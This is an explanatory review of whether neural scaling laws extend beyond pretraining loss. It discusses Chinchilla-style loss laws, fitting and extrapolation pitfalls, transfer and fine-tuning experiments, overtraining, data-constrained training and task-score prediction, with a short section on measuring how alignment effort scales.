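# Whether scaling laws hold beyond loss: transfer, task performance and alignment methods

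## What a scaling law is, and what it would take for one to hold beyond loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training on a large body of text adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Three quantities describe the size of a training run: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, which is the number of arithmetic operations, roughly 6 × N × D. The loss L (cross-entropy loss) measures the model's prediction error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over tokens and measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

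A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates some measured property of a model to its size, data or compute. Such formulas predict the loss in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, well enough to have guided the design of large models. But people usually care less about the loss itself than about whether a model handles unfamiliar material, scores well on tests and stays safe when someone tries to misuse it. Whether these properties also follow scaling laws is far less settled.

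### Two laws for the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When neither data nor compute was in short supply, the loss followed a power law in size:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

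The constant N_c, about 8.8 × 10^13, depends on how text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. On logarithmic axes the formula is a straight line, and the exponent, 0.076, is how steeply it falls. The same team found exponents of 0.095 for training tokens and 0.050 for optimally allocated compute.

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. The predicted loss is 2.38 nats for a model with one billion parameters and 1.99 for one with ten billion, though the second figure is an extrapolation because no model in the study was that large. The typical probability of the right token rises from about 9% to about 14%. Each further tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.84 again. This regularity makes a power law very convenient for planning, but halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times the parameters.

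A pure power law cannot hold forever, because it predicts that loss will approach zero, and text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that at about 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take a factor of ten, their compute law starts to predict a lower loss than their data law allows.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula:

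L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which scale can't reduce because text itself is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, because even a perfectly trained transformer of that size does worse than the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. The team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 from more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters.

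Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 applies to the whole loss, while Hoffmann's 0.34 applies to only one term of it, so the difference between them doesn't imply a large mistake. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts Hoffmann's term by more than half, but for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, that term is only 0.08 nats of a total loss of 1.94. An exponent means little without its formula, whether it describes safety or loss.

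The two teams disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. By Kaplan's fits, the best use of ten times the compute is a model 5.5 times as large trained on 1.8 times as many tokens, while by Hoffmann's both should grow about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Their formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on nearly everything they measured, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. They trace the disagreement partly to Kaplan's use of the same training length and learning-rate schedule (the plan for reducing the size of the training steps)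 for every model, and partly to the small size of many of his models.

### Fit, extrapolation, replication

A good fit is the first and weakest test of a scaling law. Kaplan's curves fitted his data very well, but the advice drawn from them still led to a generation of models trained on too little data. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) describes fitting a formula and plotting it on the same data as standard practice, and adds that several different formulas are likely to fit reasonably well.

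The fit itself can go wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the colours of dots in a published figure and found that the published constants fit them badly, because the routine that searched for the best constants had stopped too early. Rounding added to the error. Writing β as 0.28 when the estimate was 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. Their own fit gives E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The published constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter at the optimum, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla had. The corrected constants still predict that Chinchilla beats Gopher, but by 0.03 nats instead of 0.06.

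The second test is whether a law fitted to smaller models extrapolates to larger ones left out of the fit. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) found that the constants with the best fit generally do not extrapolate best, and proposed judging laws by their extrapolation error instead.

Scaling laws vary in how far they extrapolate. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, a law fitted on small runs predicted the loss of five later models to within 1%, at up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) fitted power laws to two competing training proposals to predict which would win at scale. One prediction failed before compute had grown tenfold, and the other before it had grown thirtyfold. The predicted point at which one proposal would overtake the other was more than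 ten times too high.

A scaling law's error must be small compared with the differences in loss between models. *Skaling* (2026) tested several formulas on 112 high-compute runs left out of the fit. Hoffmann's form missed by about 2.3% on average, and a newer form by 0.6%. These percentages make the formulas look more accurate than they are, because most of the loss is the floor E, which every model shares. On a loss of 2 nats, 2.3% is nearly 0.05 nats, which is about the predicted difference between Chinchilla and Gopher.

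An experiment can also miss a law that exists. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss laws on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, a range that many researchers had considered too small. No law was visible when they tried 4 or 16 settings of the hyperparameters (such as learning rate) at each size, but an accurate one appeared with 256. Even then, fits to independent batches of 128 runs agreed near the data but diverged when extrapolated further, mostly because their estimates of the loss floor differed. An alignment experiment that runs one recipe once at each size has no protection against missing a law or extrapolating it wrongly.

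The third test is replication with another family of models, another dataset or another team. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text and on computer code, and again found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) checked a law for training on limited data against its own unseen runs, then fitted the same form to another group's published runs. The form and, roughly, the exponent should replicate, but constants like N_c change with the choice of tokens. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that papers often leave out details needed to reproduce the work, which makes replication harder.

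A formula that passes all these tests still only summarizes the measured results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a fitted power law describes a regime but does not by itself identify the mechanism, so it does not guarantee that the regime will continue.

### Four properties besides loss

Transfer, or how well learning on one body of text carries over to another, is the closest of the four to loss. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and tested them on books and Wikipedia, among other sources. The loss on those sources improved in parallel with the loss on web pages, but was higher by a small, nearly constant amount. Data efficiency is the number of examples a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and in the same experiments larger models needed fewer. Both findings concern loss on general text. They don't cover fine-tuning, which means training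 a pretrained model further on a smaller, specific dataset.

Task scores differ even more from loss, because loss averages over every token while a test counts right answers. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether task scores improve as loss falls. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

The fourth property is the effectiveness of alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make a model behave as intended, such as further training on examples of good conduct or using a second model to monitor the first. No general argument ties this to loss. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 samples of text from Chinchilla and compared their toxicity scores with those of text from Gopher. The averages were 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods,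 Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5% when neither was given worked examples. The better-trained model, Chinchilla, was therefore much better on only one of these two safety-related measures. This compares one pair of models and tests no alignment method, but it makes "safety improves with scale" look like a poor candidate for a single law.

### Three readings of "the method works"

Suppose a developer asks whether a safety training recipe works on larger models. The developer can measure this in at least three ways. They can keep the recipe fixed and measure the safety level it reaches, keep the safety level fixed and measure the effort needed to reach it (the alignment burden), or measure how much capability the model loses during safety training (the alignment tax).

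These are three different things, although their names suggest otherwise. Suppose we train two models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 10 billion, on examples of refusing dangerous requests. The small model's share of unsafe answers is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so doubling the examples halves it. The large model's share starts lower but falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.

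| Measure (invented numbers) | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers after 1,000 examples | 10% | 6% |
| Examples needed to reach 1% unsafe answers | 10,000 | 36,000 |
| Exam accuracy lost at the 1% level | 2 points | 2 points |

Three researchers could each measure one row correctly and reach contradictory conclusions about how the method scales. The method works better on the larger model when the recipe is fixed but worse when the target is fixed, and the tax is the same at both sizes.

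If the target moves from 1% to 5%, the small model needs 2,000 examples and the large one needs 1,440. The burden now falls with size, even though the models and the recipe are the same. A claim about burden is therefore incomplete unless it states the target.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preprint by a single author, builds this into a definition. Alignment burden is the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a stated safety target. The target should include a limit on refusals of harmless requests, or a model that refuses everything would count as safe. Canale then proposes, for each risk r separately, a power law:

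B_r(N) = a_r × N^(α_r)

Here N stands for capability, which could be measured by parameter count, and a_r and α_r are constants to be estimated. If a developer's safety budget grows in proportion to N, the important threshold for the exponent is 1, not 0. An exponent below 1 means that safety work takes a shrinking share of the budget, and an exponent above 1 means a growing share. If the budget grows more slowly than N, the threshold is lower. In the invented example, the burden at the 1% target rises 3.6-fold for a tenfold larger model, an exponent of about 0.56, so scaling still "helps" in Canale's sense. Whether that is reassuring depends on how fast companies' safety budgets grow with model size.

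Two models cannot establish an exponent. A power law fits any two points exactly, so the fit is not a test of whether the law holds. Canale calls for at least five model sizes spanning a factor of 100, and calculates that even then, estimating the exponent to within 0.1 requires measuring the burden at each size to within about 11%. Most existing comparisons of safety across scale use two to five sizes. In Canale's first measurements, the exponents differ widely between risks.

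### Size, effort and time

Many smooth curves in the alignment literature plot results against effort, such as attack attempts, optimisation steps or training examples, rather than model size. Canale points out that the success of attacks on a model's safeguards follows regular laws in the number of attempts. Even if such a law held perfectly for every model, it would not show whether larger models are easier or harder to break.

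Kaplan and colleagues wrote down a formula that contains both kinds:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps, adjusted for the amount of text in each, and S_c is another constant. Multiplying the steps by ten shrinks only the second term, by 83%, and multiplying the parameters by ten shrinks only the first, by 16%. A single model's training curve, however clean, therefore shows only the first term's value at that model's size. To get from a law in effort to a law in size, one has to measure the effort curve at several sizes and see how its constants change, as they did in the invented example when "in proportion" became "with the square root".

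A trend over calendar time combines even more factors, because later models differ from earlier ones in size, data and method all at once. Forecasters polled in 2021 expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022. Its score is a sudden rise over Gopher's when plotted by date. A plot against compute shows the two models with different scores at the same point on the axis, and a plot against parameters shows Chinchilla ahead at a quarter of Gopher's size.

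## Training experiments on transfer and data efficiency

Researchers can measure the effects of model size and the amount of fine-tuning data together by fine-tuning pretrained models of several sizes on datasets of several sizes. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues did this with Python code as the target in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), and fitted one law to both variables. Later teams have tried other targets and formulas, and so far they don't agree on the form of the law.

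### Transfer counted in characters of Python

Hernandez and colleagues trained transformers under three curricula. Some models trained only on Python. Others trained on English text first and then on Python. The rest trained first on an equal mix of English text and code in other languages, such as C, Java and JavaScript, and then on Python. The Python data came from public GitHub repositories and totaled 22 billion characters, and the team held out 3% of it for testing. Model size and dataset size each spanned about four orders of magnitude, and every run continued until further training stopped helping.

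The team wanted to know how much Python the pretraining was worth. Suppose a pretrained model reaches some loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python. A model of the same size without pretraining needs more Python to reach the same loss, and the additional amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, D_T followed a power law in two variables:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

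N here leaves out the parameters that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. The constants depend on what the model learned from first:

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 1.9 × 10^4 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half English text, half non-Python code | 2.1 × 10^5 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Because β was the same in both rows, Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it depends only on the architecture and the target, not on the pretraining data, though two rows are weak evidence for this. They interpret α as a measure of how close the pretraining data are to the target, with a smaller value meaning closer.

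For each model size, the team estimated how much Python would bring the model within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. Data counts as scarce, and the law applies, when D_F is less than a tenth of that amount. Above that threshold the fit broke down, especially for the models already trained on other code.

For a model with 40 million parameters, pretrained on English and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, N^0.38 is about 774 and (D_F)^0.18 is about 9.7, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 1.4 × 10^8 characters. Pretraining on English was therefore equivalent to about 475 times as much Python as the model saw. With the mixed pretraining, the formula gives 5.5 × 10^8 characters, or about 1,800 times as much. The formula gives the mix an elevenfold advantage over plain English at a single character of Python, but less than a fourfold advantage at 300,000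 characters.

Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the English pretraining text. To test whether stray Python in that text explained this result, the team added a known 0.3% of Python to it. If it did, the addition should have doubled the effective data. The effective data instead grew by a factor of 4.5, so the stray amount must have been much smaller than 0.3%, and most of the original effect was transfer from English.

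### A factor of two

The case of 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters comes from the paper's opening figure, where D_T is labeled as approximately 1,000 times the fine-tuning data. The law gives a D_T less than half that large.

Part of the explanation is how Hernandez and colleagues made the fit. They plotted the fraction of effective data that came from transfer, D_T / (D_F + D_T), on logit axes, which stretch out values close to 0 and 1. For each amount of fine-tuning data, the points fell on a nearly straight line, and the lines all had about the same slope, 0.38. The team then fitted a second formula to how these lines shifted as D_F changed. When D_T is 475 times D_F, transfer accounts for 99.8% of the total, and when it is 1,000 times D_F, transfer accounts for 99.9%. These two values are almost the same point on a plot of the fraction, and even on logit axes they are only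 a third of a tenfold step apart, on a graph that covers several such steps.

Measuring errors in data rather than loss also makes them look larger, because loss falls slowly as data grow. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.095 for training tokens, a 1% error in loss becomes an 11% error in data, and the twofold gap here would correspond to an error of about 7% in loss. That exponent comes from English text and is only a rough guide to Python, and the label of 1,000 is also approximate. Still, the law is better suited to comparing orders of magnitude than to deciding how many examples to buy.

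Hernandez and colleagues chose the form of the law after looking at the plots and fitted it to all their low-data runs, without holding out larger models to test it. They extrapolated to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, but this required going two orders of magnitude higher in model size and five lower in data, and they call the result speculative.

### Parameters against examples

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or 2.4. Getting the same increase from fine-tuning data alone would take 10^(0.38/0.18), or about 130, times as much data. Hernandez and colleagues treat β as twice α, which gives 100.

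When Python data is scarce, models of different sizes with equal D_T have approximately equal loss, though this is not true in general. D_T compares each model with one of the same size trained from scratch. With little Python data, models trained from scratch reach almost the same loss whatever their size, because they are limited by data and more parameters don't help.

The figure of 100 is specific to this pair of datasets. With the mixed pretraining, the same arithmetic gives 10^(0.38/0.096), or about 9,000. These figures are large because more fine-tuning data add very little to D_T. Doubling the data raises D_T by 13% after English pretraining and by 7% after the mix. Increasing the number of parameters has the same proportional effect on D_T in both cases, since β is unchanged.

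The law also explains why, with a fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained models kept improving at a slower rate. When data are the constraint, substituting D_T for the dataset size in Kaplan's formula predicts an exponent of 0.38 × 0.095, or about 0.036, roughly half the 0.076 that Kaplan found with ample data. Hernandez and colleagues wrote down the substitution but couldn't build on it, because Kaplan's formula fitted their own from-scratch Python runs poorly. They therefore had no reliable way to convert the amount of Python that pretraining is worth into a loss.

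### Ossification

Pretraining can also hurt performance. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models with one million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when first pretrained on English. Small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size needs to learn nearly all it can. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that pretraining leaves the parameters in a state from which later training can't fully recover.

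They found it only in small models with a great deal of data, and say that large models might behave differently. Better tuning might also remove it, but they didn't investigate this. They had set the learning rate and other hyperparameters for training from scratch on English, and tried only a few other learning rates for fine-tuning. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise.

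The experiments also tested only one target, Python, and one kind of learning, next-token prediction. Hernandez and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would hold for supervised or reinforcement learning. Models are mostly trained to refuse dangerous requests with those two methods, so the law may not describe how many examples are needed to correct unsafe behaviour.

### The transfer gap, and three incompatible formulas

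Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied the amount of pretraining instead of the model size. He took 15 checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. He fine-tuned each of them on ten amounts of text from each of five sources, making 750 runs in all, and fitted a formula that an earlier team had proposed for images:

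L(p, f) = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the number of fine-tuning tokens and E is the loss floor. The transfer gap, G, is what remains inside the bracket after unlimited pretraining, so only fine-tuning data can reduce its contribution to the loss.

The gap was 2.57 for an encyclopedia of a fictional world, which GPT-3.5 had written for the experiment, but only 0.17 for recent mathematics papers. By the last checkpoint, after 143,000 steps, the pretraining term for the encyclopedia had shrunk to 0.05. Further pretraining could reduce the bracket by only about 2% for the encyclopedia, compared with about 20% for the mathematics papers. A developer who cares about the encyclopedia should collect more of it, but halving the reducible part of the loss would take about 280 times the fine-tuning data, given the fitted β of 0.123.

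The transfer gap depends on more than how different two datasets are. Barnett expected a large gap for the genome of a house cat but got 0.55, less than half the gap for a statistics textbook. He attributes this to the genome having little structure for a language model to learn, so most of the loss is irreducible and fine-tuning can remove little of it.

Barnett tested extrapolation by fitting the formula to runs below a threshold in pretraining and fine-tuning data and predicting the runs above it. He repeated this with many thresholds. On the encyclopedia, the only dataset for which he gives the result, the typical error was 0.126 with the best of several settings of the fitting procedure. *Skaling* reports that Hoffmann's formula had less than half that error on held-out pretraining runs. Barnett got practically the same error after deleting E, the floor, from the formula, so his data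 could hardly determine its value. His largest fine-tuning dataset had 1,100 tokens, a page or two of text. He used only one model size, so the study can't test Hernandez's β.

His formula also conflicts with Hernandez's law. Setting p to its starting value gives the loss of a model without pretraining. The formula then implies that the extra data this model would need to match a pretrained one is a fixed multiple of the fine-tuning data, however much there is. Under Hernandez's law, the multiple falls by a factor of 6.6 each time the fine-tuning data grow tenfold. With Barnett's constants for the encyclopedia, the fixed multiple is more than 10^16, which is absurd. He trained no model from scratch, and his earliest checkpoint had already been trained on half a billion tokens, so the formula probably shouldn't be extended to a model without pretraining.

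Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, proposed a third form for image classifiers. Their error rate is a floor plus three separate power laws:

Error = E_∞ + D_p^−α / λ_p + M^−β / λ_m + D_f^−γ / λ_f

D_p is the amount of pretraining data, M the model size, D_f the amount of fine-tuning data, and each λ a constant. Adding the terms implies that another thousand fine-tuning images remove the same amount of error whether pretraining was long or short. In Barnett's formula, which multiplies the terms, those images remove less error after longer pretraining. The two formulas would therefore lead to different decisions about whether to spend money on pretraining or on fine-tuning examples.

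Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models of four sizes, from 2.5 million to 38 million parameters, on four image datasets. Their exponents for fine-tuning data are fairly steady, between 0.33 and 0.60, but their exponents for model size range from 0.8 to 25.4. At 25.4, doubling the model's size divides the model-size term by about 45 million, so the term matters only for the smallest model. This isn't a believable law of model size. Yang and colleagues suggest that the dataset with that exponent, which has tiny images and only ten categories, benefits unusually sharply from scale. A simpler possibility is that four sizes were too few to determine the exponent.

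Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, faced a similar shortage of data points when they gathered 327 papers on robot learning. They fitted a power law with a floor to the reported success rates in each paper that had at least three points. Such a curve has three free constants, so three points are too few to test it, just as two are too few to test a plain power law.

### When loss transfers and usefulness doesn't

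A model can get better at predicting the symbols in a new dataset without getting better at the task people want it for. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, measured the two separately. They trained models to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as strings of symbols, then tested them on 36 tasks, each predicting a property of a molecule. In one test, they fine-tuned the whole model on the task. In the other, a linear probe, they froze the model and trained only a linear layer on top, which shows how much of the needed information the model already represents in a form that layer can use.

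They increased model size, data and training time one at a time. The pretraining loss fell in all three experiments, as did the loss on the molecules from the 36 tasks. By the measure Hernandez and colleagues used, transfer therefore improved throughout.

The task results were less regular. Larger models usually did better. Increasing the data from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens usually helped, but adding more brought little improvement and sometimes made the results worse. Training for longer was the least reliable way to improve results. Fine-tuned performance levelled off early, and linear-probe performance tended to decline. On 26 of the 36 tasks, a lower pretraining loss went with a worse linear-probe result as training continued.

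The experiments on data and training time used an extreme setup. The model had only 4.9 million parameters, and one pass through the full dataset gave it about 8,700 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The study shows that task results can get worse even when loss follows a smooth law, including loss on the target's own data. It doesn't show that longer training is normally harmful.

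### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Language models have shown a related problem at less extreme ratios. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints with more pretraining were always better. After it, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on standard benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

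The finding matters for alignment because developers use this kind of fine-tuning to align models. The team measured only helpfulness and general ability, so the finding doesn't show that the longer-trained model was less safe.

The team found no such decline in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The smaller model's decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger one had only reached about 430. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, which nobody has established, a model with 7 billion parameters would reach that point at around 17 trillion tokens, not far above the 15 trillion used to train Llama-3-8B, released in 2024.

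The OLMo checkpoints all come from one training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later checkpoints differ from the earlier ones in more than the amount of data. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens each, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. As pretraining increased, the loss after adding noise first fell, because the benefit of additional pretraining outweighed the additional damage, and then rose once the additional damage was greater. Fine-tuning with a fixed, large enough learning rate produced the same U-shaped curve.

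The team reproduced the effect mathematically in a network with two linear layers, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the loss by σ². But the noise then disturbs that pattern too, which adds at least 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the width of the network and γ² is the variance of the noise. Later patterns are weaker, and once σ falls below 2dγ², learning another pattern increases the loss overall.

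In practice, developers adjust the learning rate to the model, and this changes the result. Springer and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of a 30-million-parameter model on six tasks, choosing the best learning rate for the task each time. Long pretraining eventually worsened performance on the fine-tuning task in two of the six cases and loss on ordinary web text in four. So overtraining more often damaged what the model had learned in pretraining than its performance on the new task.

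*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes overtrained models as more prone both to learn new features and to forget old ones. This is almost the opposite of ossification, in which a pretrained model has trouble absorbing new data. The paper traces the problem to sharpness (how steeply the loss rises when the parameters change) and attributes the sharpness to the falling learning rate in pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports experiments on models with 60 million parameters, trained on up to 192 billion tokens. Both a higher peak learning rate and an optimiser that favours flatter regions of the loss reduced the sharpness encountered in fine-tuning.

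Changing how a model is fine-tuned can also reduce degradation. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that shifting gradually from the pretraining objective to the instruction-tuning objective caused less degradation than switching abruptly. Mixing some pretraining examples into the fine-tuning data also reduced it. A formula that contains only the number of pretraining tokens can't account for this, because two developers can fine-tune the same checkpoint differently and get different amounts of degradation.

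Sharpness probably doesn't explain the chemistry results. Sagawa and Kojima kept the learning rate constant after its initial rise. Their measure of curvature fell steadily during pretraining, but the linear-probe results got worse.

### Fixed data, growing compute

The overtraining experiments had plentiful data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, instead ask what a developer should do with a fixed dataset and unlimited compute. They cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

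The obvious answer is to repeat the data, but Kim and colleagues found that enough repetition raises the loss. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, and with enough repetitions the models overfitted, meaning they learned the peculiarities of the training text and got worse on new text. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, had fitted a law in which each repetition is worth less than the one before, but the loss never rises. They had also seen overfitting but left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit, so their law describes repetition only up to the point where it starts to do harm.

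Larger models didn't solve the problem. Even after Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of repetitions for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. What helped was weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero during training and so discourages overfitting. The usual value is 0.1. The best value for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times as high. With weight decay tuned for each size, the loss fell steadily from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters and followed a power law:

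L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

N is in billions of parameters. The exponent is three times the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for model size, but the first term is already below 0.04 at 1.4 billion parameters. Under this formula, a larger model trained in the same way could therefore lower the loss by at most 0.04.

Whether larger models learn more from each example depends on the tuning. With 200 million tokens and standard weight decay, the gains from size stopped somewhere above 600 million parameters, but with tuned weight decay they continued, though they kept shrinking. This casts some doubt on the size of Hernandez's D_T, because his team measured transfer against from-scratch models that stopped improving with size and used hyperparameters tuned for much larger datasets. Better-tuned from-scratch models might have needed less Python data to match the pretrained ones, in which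 case the law overstates how much data pretraining replaces.

Kim and colleagues got better results by training several models independently and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the projected limit for a single model of any size. They think this works because each model tends to pick up different features of the same data.

To express these gains as data, the team asked how many tokens the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. They trained it on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve through the four results. The savings at 200 million tokens were:

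| Recipe | Projected best loss | Data saving at the projected limit | Data saving of the best model actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | – | – |
| Single model, tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Ensemble of larger models | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The projection adds little for single models but a good deal for ensembles, where it rests on fits to other fits. The team first extrapolated each model size to an infinite number of ensemble members, and then extrapolated those results to infinitely large members. They did this at each of the four dataset sizes and fitted the final curve to the four resulting limits. The result from the ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, is safer to rely on.

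Kim and colleagues also predict that the savings will persist with more data. The curves for the three recipes have nearly equal exponents, 0.23 to 0.24, and similar floors. If both were exactly equal, the ratio between the recipes' data needs would be the same at every scale. But with exponents this small, a 5% error in the ratio of two curves' coefficients changes the data saving by about 23%. Each curve has three fitted constants and only four points, and the largest dataset is more than 9,000 times smaller than the one used to train Llama-3-8B. The team describes these fits as noisy.

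The gains carried over to tasks. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by loss alone and ran three question-answering benchmarks only at the end. Their best ensemble beat their best model with standard weight decay by an average of 9%. They also continued pretraining the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The team count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data.

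That comparison is between a tuned training recipe and an untuned one. Smaller batches and repeated data alone raised the score of the single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, and the 73-billion-token model was trained with neither. High weight decay, which was important when training from scratch, didn't help here.

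## Training experiments on task scores

Kim's lower losses came with better test scores, but a developer trying to predict a larger model's score needs a formula that connects compute to the score.

Developers usually predict a model's test score in two steps. They first fit a scaling law for a loss using small models and extrapolate it to the planned model. Then they fit a curve relating the small models' losses to their test scores, and read off the score at the predicted loss. The first step is familiar from Hoffmann's work. The second adds the assumption that scores depend on loss in a way simple enough to learn from small models.

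### Good averages, poor single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. For the second step they used an exponential curve:

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Err is the share of questions a model gets wrong, averaged over tasks, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. The team fitted the curve to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the average error on 17 tasks for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. When the training data was RedPajama, a large public text collection, the prediction was off by 0.05% of the true error rate.

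That number is partly luck. When the team left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error grew to 10.64%. The error was 3.6% for a smaller model trained on 900 billion tokens and 2.9% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on another dataset. The method can probably predict to within a few percent, which is still good for a target that took 20 times the compute of the models in the fit.

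Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most sensible continuation of a short description, the relative error was between 26% and 82%, depending on the training data. If a model actually got 40% of the questions wrong, a relative error of 80% would mean a forecast of 72% or 8%. Averaging over tasks helps because their irregularities partly cancel, but it doesn't help a developer who is worried about one particular dangerous ability.

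Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict the scores of two large models on individual tasks. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. To make the predictions, they trained a "ladder" of 16 smaller models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute for the two large models.

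They used a task loss, which is the model's prediction error on the correct answer to each question, instead of the loss on general text. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder. On four of eight tasks, including HellaSwag and MMLU, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the true score. The average error across all eight tasks was about 4 points. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, where they missed by about 17% of the true score.

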